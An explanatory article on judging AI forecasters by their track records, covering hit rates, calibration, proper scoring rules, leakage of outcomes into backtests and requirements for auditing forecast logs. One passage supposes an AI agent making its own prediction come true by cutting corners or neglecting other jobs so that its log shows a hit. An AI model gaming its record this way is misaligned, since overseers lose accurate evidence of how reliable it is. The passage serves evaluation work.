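# Evaluating AI forecasts and self-predictions by their track records when the hit rate does not settle

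## What a track record of forecasts is and when its hit rate fails to settle

A probability forecast states how likely an event is before the outcome is known. For example, it might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or an 80% chance that a parliament passes a bill by June. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and bookmakers, doctors and election analysts use them too. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now produce them in large numbers. People ask these models about wars, prices and elections, and also about the models' own work, such as whether code a model has just written will pass its tests. A model's forecast of its own success or behaviour is called a self-prediction.

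A track record starts with a forecast log, a dated record of forecasts written down before the outcomes are known, with the outcomes added later. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather-forecasting specialists, compares a forecast to an experiment, which is not complete until its outcome is known. A forecast number alone is not a usable entry. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting question about an event includes a rule for deciding the answer and a date for applying it, and the forecaster may use only information available before the forecast. A question resolves when its outcome goes into the log. For example, "Will the union and the port sign an agreement by 30 June?" can properly resolve, but "Will the port strike end soon?" never can, because "soon" doesn't set a date for deciding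 the answer.

The best but slowest way to build a log is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this often takes months or years. Researchers who want faster results run a backtest, which uses questions whose outcomes they already know, and accept the risk of leakage, where information about the outcome reaches a forecaster that is not supposed to have it.

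### Why one outcome proves so little

On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning. The New York Times gave her 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Donald Trump won. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017) describes the dispute that followed. Some forecasters blamed the polls. Others saw no failure, because a 70% chance of one result leaves a 30% chance of the other.

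That defence is correct, but any forecaster who avoids 0% and 100% can use it. The outcome still provided some evidence. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28% chance and the Consortium gave him 1%, so his victory favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast over the Consortium's by a factor of 28. That is about as much evidence as a single event can provide, and most provide far less. Crane and Martin conclude that nobody can judge a method by whether it "worked" once, and that people must judge it beforehand by the relevance of its data and the soundness of its model. Their advice suits a polling model whose assumptions an outsider can read. It is harder to follow with a language model, because even its developers only partly understand its inner workings, so evaluators rely on its track record.

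There is also some doubt about what a probability for a single day means. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) describes a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities to explain a 30% chance of rain. Some took it to mean that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. The standard meteorological reading is that rain follows three out of ten days with weather like today's. This turns a claim about one day into a claim about a group of days, which we can test against a log of forecasts and outcomes. Dawid compares forecasts with what happened and leaves aside whether tomorrow has a "true" probability, since nobody could observe one.

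### Hit rate, calibration, discrimination and score

The running example is an invented log of 400 forecasts by an AI system, each giving a probability of 80%. Once all the questions have resolved, 308 of the predicted events have happened and 92 have not.

The hit rate is the share of a group of forecasts whose predicted outcome happened, which is 77% in the invented log. Meteorologists use the same term for the share of actual events that were forecast, and the two can differ a good deal. In a made-up year of rain forecasts from the Joint Working Group, it rained on 82 of the 120 days with a forecast of rain, or 68%. But there were 105 rainy days in all, so the forecaster had correctly forecast 78% of them. The invented log's 77% is calculated the same way as the 68%, which the group calls the success ratio.

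A hit rate means little unless we know what the forecaster claimed and how hard the questions were. Forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season are nearly always right, but they are of little use because the outcome is so easy to predict. Part of the missing information comes from calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system gives each of 400 events an 80% chance, about 320 should happen. If 308 happen, the shortfall of 12 could easily be due to luck. But if the system had given each event a 99% chance, about 396 should have happened, and 308 would show that it was badly overconfident.

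A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day will be perfectly calibrated over the year, even though the forecast is the same before a storm as during a drought. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), a study of solar radiation forecasts, notes that a constant forecast equal to the event's frequency in the sample being tested is calibrated by definition. A real forecaster has only last year's frequency to go on, so this calibration depends on this year resembling last year.

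The rain forecaster lacks discrimination (often called "resolution" in the literature), the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 50% every day, while the other alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps people plan around the rain. Like the constant rain forecast, the invented log gives every event the same probability, so it contains no evidence on whether the system can tell a likely event from an unlikely one.

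A score measures how close each forecast came to the outcome and averages the results. The most familiar is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result by reporting the probability they believe. Because the score depends on both calibration and discrimination, it can improve while calibration gets worse. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and one forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope. One in a hundred does, so the calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, which is 20% where the forecast was 10%, so the calibration looks poor. But the informed forecaster's Brier score is about a seventh lower. The calibration looks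 poor partly because the group is small. With only one pope to elect, the share of the five front-runners who win can only be 20% or zero.

Calibration is the easiest of these qualities to correct from outside. If a system's 80% forecasts come true 77% of the time, a reader can take every 80% to mean 77%. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can in principle always enforce calibration after the fact, but it cannot improve discrimination. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) includes a forecaster whose forecasts have the wrong sign. They are badly calibrated but still informative, and a reader who knows about the reversal can undo it.

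All such repairs assume that the next hundred forecasts will behave like the last hundred.

### Why a hit rate may keep moving

A hit rate settles if it approaches one fixed value as the log grows. People expect this because coins and dice behave that way, but Dawid notes that nobody can observe an endless series of tosses, so the existence of a limiting frequency "must remain an assumption". He adds that someone who knows of no difference between the cases, and so does not care in which order they arrive, is committed to believing that the frequency will settle. This does not apply to someone who thinks the coin is wearing out with use, and forecast logs often resemble the worn coin. Their hit rates can keep moving in several ways.

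The log may hold too few cases for the hit rate to settle. Each outcome accounts for ten percentage points of the hit rate in a log of ten forecasts, but only a quarter of a point in a log of 400. When the events are rare, collecting enough cases can take longer than an evaluator's lifetime. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate that a forecaster who calls three presidential elections in four correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, for a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. In *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, Berry (2024) disputes this pessimism and argues that various statistical methods can give a timely answer.

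Drift is a change over time in the forecaster, the world or the mix of questions that alters the hit rate. For example, analysts learn something different from polls now that few people have landline telephones. A single hit rate for the whole log averages over the change and may not match the hit rate in any period.

Outcomes can also be correlated because they share a cause, so forecasts about them tend to succeed or fail together. A polling error that misleads a forecaster about one American state will probably mislead them about its neighbours, so fifty state results amount to far fewer than fifty separate tests. The hit rate then jumps as whole batches of forecasts turn out right or wrong at once.

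Finally, the hit rate may have no limit. If good and bad spells alternate, and each lasts long enough to outweigh much of what came before, the running hit rate swings back and forth forever. We can't tell from a finite log whether a sequence behaves this way.

### What changes when the forecaster is an AI system

Human forecasters' records have these difficulties too, but they arise sooner with AI systems. Developers replace one version of a model with the next within months, while many of the questions worth asking take a year or more to resolve, so an evaluator may finish scoring a system that nobody still uses. Pooling the versions introduces drift into the record, but starting a new record for each version leaves too few cases. A version can also change without a change of name if its developer rewrites the instructions that accompany every question or connects it to a different search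 engine.

A single model can also answer thousands of related questions in an afternoon, but those answers may provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because many of them may share one mistake. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in September 2024 forecasting American politics and economics for 2025. Many of those questions, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended on who won the presidential election that November. Two models that differed only in which winner they assumed would therefore get very different scores across the whole set. A panel of human forecasters is likely to hold a range of assumptions about the election, so their mistakes partly cancel.

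Unlike in weather forecasting, in some fields the forecast, or the forecaster, may change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, describes customers who rearrange their finances to suit a credit-scoring model until the model stops working. In some cases no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong. The solution is to give two forecasts, one for a world with distancing and one for a world without it.

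A hit rate can rise without any change in the forecaster, and someone watching only the hit rate could mistake the rise for improvement. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 participants chose five times between taking one box and taking two. One box always held a dollar. The other held three dollars if an "AI" had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. There was no AI. The prediction was always one box for some participants and always two for the rest, and everyone saw the result after each round. Over the five rounds, the accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, mainly because people in the two-box prediction group increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado call the pattern self-fulfilling, but ordinary learning may explain much of it, since the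 three-dollar box was always empty in that group and taking it alone earned nothing.

An AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, can influence the outcomes it forecasts more directly. If it predicts that a repair will be finished by Friday and is also doing the repair, it can make the forecast come true by working on it, cutting corners, or putting other jobs aside. The log will show a hit in each case. Xu and colleagues also warn that when an agent has broad permission to use tools, a forecasting error can cause harm by leading to an unnecessary order or alert.

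### The decisions that a record informs

An evaluator logs forecasts to decide which source to believe when an AI system, a human expert and a betting market disagree, and how much oversight of the system to keep. Oversight means a check, a limit or a human decision between the system's forecast and any action based on it. Reliance, its opposite, means acting on the forecast without checking it. Dawid, writing about parole decisions, thinks that a forecaster whose past predictions have passed a suitable range of tests has earned "some limited confidence" in the next one.

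How much an unsettled hit rate limits a track record's usefulness depends on the decision. To choose between two forecasters, we only need to compare them on the same questions. If the world changes and those questions get harder, both forecasters will often do worse, so the comparison may stay the same even as their hit rates change. Deciding whether to keep checking a forecaster's work depends on how likely the next forecast is to fail and what happens if it does. If each of the 92 failures in the invented log meant carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, the difference between 77% and 80% would hardly matter. But if each one released an unrecoverable payment, even a hit rate that had settled at exactly 80% would be a poor reason to remove the check.

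## Recording forecasts before the outcomes are known

A hit rate can inform these decisions only if the log records every forecast and when the system made it. Later analysis cannot repair a log that omits failures or includes "forecasts" made after the event.

### What each entry must hold

Each entry needs the exact question and the rule for deciding the answer. Without a written rule, whoever enters the outcome can pick the reading that makes the forecast right. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. "Who will win?" is too vague for a knockout match, because the teams can be level after 90 minutes and one of them will still advance. The researchers therefore used the result after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, and asked separately which team would advance.

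The entry also needs the probability as a number, the deadline, the date the question resolved, and the actual time of the forecast, not just the planned time. Schröder and colleagues requested forecasts 24 hours and two hours before kick-off, and stored both the planned and the actual time of each request. If a two-hour request had run three hours late, a model with web search could have looked up the score during the match.

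The entry should give the exact model version, not just the product name. It should also include the full prompt and the tools the model used, which may differ from those available to it. In the World Cup test, models with access to web search visibly used it for only 84.5% of their forecasts, and one model did so for only 48.4%. A log that recorded only whether search was available would not have shown which forecasts used it.

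The pages a system reads can affect its score as much as the model it uses. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the results of four commercial search services on the same questions. Its Brier score varied by up to 0.043 between services, while four different models using the same service differed by 0.027. Unless the log includes the retrieved pages, nobody can tell later whether a better score came from a better forecaster or a better search engine. The pages also show whether the system could have copied a market price.

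### Keeping every forecast

Suppose that 60 of the 400 forecasts in the invented log took much longer than the rest to resolve, and that another 20 led to a dispute about the outcome. Of these, 30 of the slow forecasts and 8 of the disputed ones came true. An evaluator who leaves them out gets a different hit rate:

| Forecasts counted | Came true | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 308 | 400 | 77.0% |
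| Without the slow ones | 278 | 340 | 81.8% |
| Without the slow or disputed ones | 270 | 320 | 84.4% |

The system's 80% forecasts now look slightly too cautious instead of slightly too confident.

Forecasts on slow questions often fail at a higher rate. If a question asks whether something will happen by 31 December, a "yes" can be logged the day it happens, but a "no" usually has to wait for the deadline. Anyone who calculates the hit rate in October will count many of the successes and few of the failures. Waiting until every question in a batch has reached its deadline is safer. If that is impossible, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest possible hit rates. If 270 of 400 forecasts are known successes and 80 outcomes are missing, the full hit rate must lie between 67.5% (270/400) and 87.5% (350/400).

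Evaluators sometimes have to annul a question because it has no usable answer, for example when an agency stops publishing the figures. The log should still include annulled questions, so that readers can account for every question asked. Tao and colleagues report that they started with 150 questions and scored 144, because one was cancelled and five were still open.

The log should also include failed attempts to forecast. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent with and without a running summary of its evidence and current estimate. When the agent used Kimi K2.5, it submitted forecasts for 82.4% of the prediction-market questions with the summary but only 6.2% without it. The summary appeared to bring large gains, but each failure had been counted as a forecast of 50%. Murphy left these results out of the comparison because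 they mixed forecast quality with the ability to submit a forecast at all.

When a system forecasts the same question more than once, the evaluator should set a rule for scoring those forecasts before the outcome is known. If the evaluator runs the system five times on a yes-or-no question and can choose afterwards which answer to keep, even five coin tosses would include at least one correct answer 31 times in 32. The rule should also cover updates. A system that gave an event a 30% chance in March and a 95% chance on the day before it happened made two forecasts, and the evaluator should log both.

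### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the outcome cannot leak because it does not exist when the forecast is recorded. But live tests are slow, so researchers keep building backtests. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for example, introduces a backtest with 287 questions in nine fields. Agents search an archive and the web for material from before a set date.

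ForecastGym is a compromise between live forecasting and testing models on resolved questions. For two weeks in September 2026, Tao and colleagues queried the four search services every two days about questions that were still open, and saved the results. After the questions resolved, they could run any model on the saved pages, in the original order, as often as they liked. This keeps later material out of the search results, but a model could still have learned the outcomes in training. They therefore rank a model only on batches that opened after its release, so each new model needs a new batch.

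### How outcomes leak into backtests

Paleka and colleagues describe three ways a backtest can give away answers, and the least obvious is the choice of questions. A backtest can use only questions that have already resolved, which sometimes reveals the answer. Take a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, so a system that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues needed no forecasting for this reason. In PROPHET, a benchmark from 2025, the share was at least 10%. They recommend using a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

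A related problem is that questions written from the news after the event contain hints about the answer, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers, simple programs that pick "yes" or "no", got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

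Outcomes also leak through search. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Publishers often update a page without changing its date. For example, a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Old articles also carry sidebars with current headlines, and some pages display the wrong date. Even an omission can reveal the answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war.

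El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks by giving the model gpt-oss-120b pages on 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. They used only questions for which the search had returned the answer, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

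Tao and colleagues found the same problem in search services sold to AI developers. They repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were public, with date filters on, and the results nearly stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Even with correct dates, some of the problem would remain, because today's search engines also rank old pages using what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, results about US politics ranked near the top, although that date had no special link with politics until the riot at the Capitol in 2021.

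The last route is the model's own memory. Developers publish a cutoff date for their training data, but only as a rough guide for users. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not add recent news to its standing instructions. Asking a model to ignore what it knows does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models kept their advantage on questions from before the cutoff even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction.

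### Measuring how much leakage helps

The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores better on questions that resolved before its cutoff than on questions that resolved after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score. Such gaps can arise without leakage because a model knows most about the period around its cutoff, and that knowledge gradually goes out of date.

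Zhang and Stadie prove that more backtest data cannot separate this advantage from leakage. Let *m* be the measured Brier score and *m*₀ the score without leaked information. The inflation is *B* = *m*₀ − *m*, but we can observe only *m*, and *m*₀ could be anything from *m* to 1. If the measured score is 0.15, the inflation could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.85.

One way to estimate how much leaked outcomes inflate a model's score is to compare it with a clean model, meaning one that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the first model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same questions. Ageing knowledge accounts for 0.04 of the first model's 0.06 decline, so the estimated inflation is the remaining 0.02, and the adjusted pre-cutoff score is 0.17. The method assumes that both models' knowledge ages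 in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used the old and much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model for a recent Qwen model, they got an apparent inflation of 0.055. With a better-matched clean model, they found no significant leakage.

Even a small leak of information about the outcome can distort a forecast's score considerably. If the leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome, the Brier score falls by a share *w*(2 − *w*). For example, a forecast of 40% for an event that happens scores 0.36. Moving it halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction that knowing the outcome would give.

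Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Across 988 questions, a single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score of the copy trained on it by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063.

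One of the commercial models tested for forecasting, GPT-5.5, showed clear signs of leakage. Its advantage over archived live forecasts from two related models was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after. An evaluator can't simply correct the model's score by that amount, because the same kind of estimate was too high in the planted test, at 0.052 when the true average inflation was 0.024. When GPT-5.5 was compared with models from other companies, the difference was smaller, at 0.034, and not statistically significant.

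Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested memory more directly in *Reading or Remembering?* by giving models only a calendar quarter and asking whether US economic growth had been above 2%. They measured AUC, the chance that a model rates a random strong quarter above a random weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Some models whose training text ended too early to cover most of the outcomes still reached 0.64, apparently through general assumptions about dates and eras. A score of 0.6 therefore does not prove memory. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a set of models that could not have known the answers.

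It is less clear whether this memory improves real forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to estimate current GDP growth. The models with possible memory reduced the typical error by at most 3.4% compared with the memory-free ones, but with only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 9%.

Murphy tried to prevent leaks. His system used date-limited search, a language model that discarded pages with later information, data tools that stopped at the forecast date, and a block on sites that would report the outcome. A different language model then audited the search results for 200 questions. It flagged 21 of the nearly 1,400 results that had passed the filter, or about 1.5%. But these came from 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search, or 18%, and a single page can reveal an answer.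 The filter had also discarded 577 results that the auditing model considered clean, so the agent may have lost evidence that a live forecaster would have had. *OracleProto* (2026), which compares leakage checks, notes that Murphy's filter relies on language models' verdicts throughout.

### When AI writes and resolves the questions

Large logs need more questions than people can easily write and resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave both jobs to AI agents. In the autumn of 2025 the agents drafted 14,073 questions about the coming months, mostly from news articles, and checks reduced these to 1,499. In January 2026 three agents looked up each outcome, and a fourth, using a different model, stepped in when they disagreed.

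A human expert then checked 100 of the outcomes and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the agents should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, which compares well with about 8% on Metaculus. But the agents annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, when the estimate implies that nearly 60 needed it. The agents also tended to treat a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened. This is reasonable for an event that would be widely reported, such as an American attack on Greenland, but not for one that might get little coverage, such as the addition of a few names to a sanctions list.

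Errors like these can make a good forecaster look overconfident. Suppose a system's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, but 5% of the outcomes are logged backwards. The expected hit rate is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%, the figure in the invented log. With 2% of outcomes reversed, which is closer to what the expert found, it would be 78.8%.

### A specification for auditors

An auditor can hold a log to these requirements:

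1. Every entry contains the exact question, resolution rule, deadline, probability, time of forecast, model version, full prompt, tools used and pages retrieved. The outcome and its date come later, in separate fields.
2. Before any outcome is public, the operator gives an outside party a hash of the entries, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them.
3. The totals add up. Every forecast that anyone requested appears as scored, open, annulled or failed, and the hit rate comes with upper and lower limits for any missing outcomes.
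4. Written rules from before the first outcome cover repeated forecasts, failed attempts and annulments. The people who apply them cannot see the forecasts.
5. Backtests have their own hit rate, separate from live forecasts. Each comes with the saved search results and an estimate of leakage, including the comparison behind that estimate.
6. Someone who has not seen the forecasts rechecks a random sample of outcomes, and the operator publishes the error rate.

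## Scoring the forecasts and measuring calibration

Once the log is complete, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring each forecast against its outcome. The choice of rule matters because forecasters adapt to it. Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that weather forecasters were often "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected, because it improved their scores. He proposed a scoring rule that would give them no reason to hedge.

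### The Brier score

On a yes-or-no question, a forecast's Brier score is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score for a whole log is the average over its forecasts, which ranges from 0 if every forecast was certain and right to 1 if every forecast was certain and wrong. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", which gives twice the modern figure, so published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

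Suppose that an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Multiplying this out gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*². Adding and subtracting *p*² then gives

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The second part is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the only report with the best expected score. If the event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21 and reporting 90% gives 0.25. Forecasters never know the true probability, but the same calculation works with the probability they believe, so they should expect their best score from reporting that.

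A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting its honest probability. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score because it is strictly proper. It does not use trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events.

### Hit rates and the logarithmic score

A hit rate ignores how confident each forecast was, so it does not reward honest probabilities over exaggerated ones. If an event has a 70% chance, every forecast above 50% is correct 70% of the time, and a forecaster who honestly says 70% does as well as one who says 99%. For this reason, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) lists the measure as proper but not strictly proper. Training a system only to raise its hit rate would not stop it from writing 99% beside everything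 it considered likely.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is perfect and more negative numbers are worse. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The log score is also strictly proper. The expected results for an event with a 70% chance are:

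| Report | Hit rate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The log score has the advantage of ignoring how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among outcomes that did not happen. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given 55% to a win, 45% to a draw and nothing to a loss, while another had given 50%, 30% and 20%. The log score ranks the first forecaster higher, but the Brier score ranks the second higher, even though the first gave the actual result a higher probability. This difference disappears on yes-or-no questions.

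Log scores also give the same total whether a forecast is made in one step or several. A forecaster might give a team a 50% chance of winning its semi-final and then a 50% chance of winning the final, or a single 25% chance of winning both. These are the same forecast, and if the team wins both matches, they get the same total log score. Their Brier scores differ, with a total of 0.50 for the two-step forecast and 0.56 for the single one.

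The drawback is shown in the bottom row of the table. If a system forecasts 0% once and the event happens, its average log score is minus infinity, however good its other thousand forecasts were. MacKay thinks this is sometimes fair, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. Many evaluators limit the penalty so that one typing error can't decide the result, but some ways of doing this reward dishonest forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast, shows that the score stops being proper if the evaluator treats any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. For example, if an event has a 99.95% chance, reporting 100% has a better expected score than reporting 99.95%, because the penalty for a miss is the same and the score for a hit is slightly better. A safer method is to raise every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%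 and lower every forecast above 99.9% to 99.9% before scoring. No report then has a better expected score than the honest one, though forecasts of 99.9% and 100% get the same score.

Errors in the recorded outcomes cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues work through a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a fixed share of outcomes is recorded backwards. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, close to the rate Bosse and colleagues estimated for their AI-resolved questions, a forecaster who knows every true probability can improve its log score by never forecasting below 9% or above 91%. The average improvement is small, about 0.005 on a score of −0.55. But when the true answer is nearly certain, one wrong entry can lose a forecaster more points than hundreds of good forecasts gain. Wrong entries also distort the Brier score, but a single one can't worsen the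 score on its question by more than 1.

The Brier score also gives little weight to errors about rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a forecaster says 1 in 100. The expected penalty is 0.00008, the same as for saying 50.9% about a coin toss. Under the log score, the penalty for the first mistake is about 40 times as large as for the second. This matters when the forecaster is needed mainly for rare events. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half of the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has an average Brier score of 0.125. One that knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but cuts its score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score,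 the log score and calibration together.

### Gambling for first place

Under a proper score, honest forecasts earn the best score on average, but they don't necessarily give a model the best chance of finishing first. In Paleka and colleagues' election example, a careful model would forecast each question once for each possible winner and average the answers, weighted by each candidate's chances. If the candidates were evenly matched, a model that assumed the same winner throughout would have about a 50% chance of beating the careful model across the whole set of questions.

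In one example, a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of other tosses will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every toss and gets a log score of −0.69 per toss. One gambler always says 67% and another always says 33%. The gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly gets about −0.64 per toss, and the other gets about −0.87. Each gambler's expected score is about −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's. But in a long series, the honest forecaster almost always comes second, behind the gambler who guessed correctly.

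People do gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had shaped his answers to maximise his chance of winning. MacKay reports doing the reverse in 2010, in a football forecasting tournament in the mathematics department at the University of York. He was leading with a few matches to go, so he gave more cautious forecasts than he believed, to protect his lead. After the department adopted the log score, some players staked everything near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

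It is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that these models are consistent enough to apply one assumption throughout a test. But a leaderboard can produce the same result without anyone intending it. If developers enter dozens of models with different biases, the top model is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit that year's events, and its score will overstate its ability.

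Moderate errors worsen a forecaster's score only slightly, so luck can easily outweigh them. MacKay considers someone who says 60% about events that have a 50% chance. Over 100 independent questions, this person has a 16% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to about 2%.

Collecting every forecast before the first outcome is known prevents late gambles, but a forecaster can still bet on an election at the start. To limit the effect of such a bet, Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that any one election affects only one period. Any reward should be proportional to the score. MacKay points out that a bonus for passing a threshold makes a proper score improper, and a rule such as "deploy the system if its Brier score is below 0.15" sets such a threshold. A developer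 whose system is likely to fall just short has a reason to make its forecasts bolder.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A single score does not show what a forecaster is good or bad at. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that do:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and discrimination, we group forecasts with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened in the whole log. Both averages give more weight to larger groups. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall frequency. It depends only on the events and is highest when half of them happen.

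The formula follows from the algebra used to prove that the Brier score is proper. If events in a group happen with frequency *g* and the forecast is *q*, the group's average score is *g*(1 − *g*) + (*q* − *g*)². The second term is the calibration error. The average of *g*(1 − *g*) over all the groups equals the uncertainty minus the discrimination, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows step by step.

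Here is a made-up log of 100 forecasts, in which 40 of the events happened:

| Forecast | Number | Happened | Frequency | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.020 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002 | 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.007 | 0.070 |

The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240, so the Brier score is 0.007 − 0.070 + 0.240 = 0.177.

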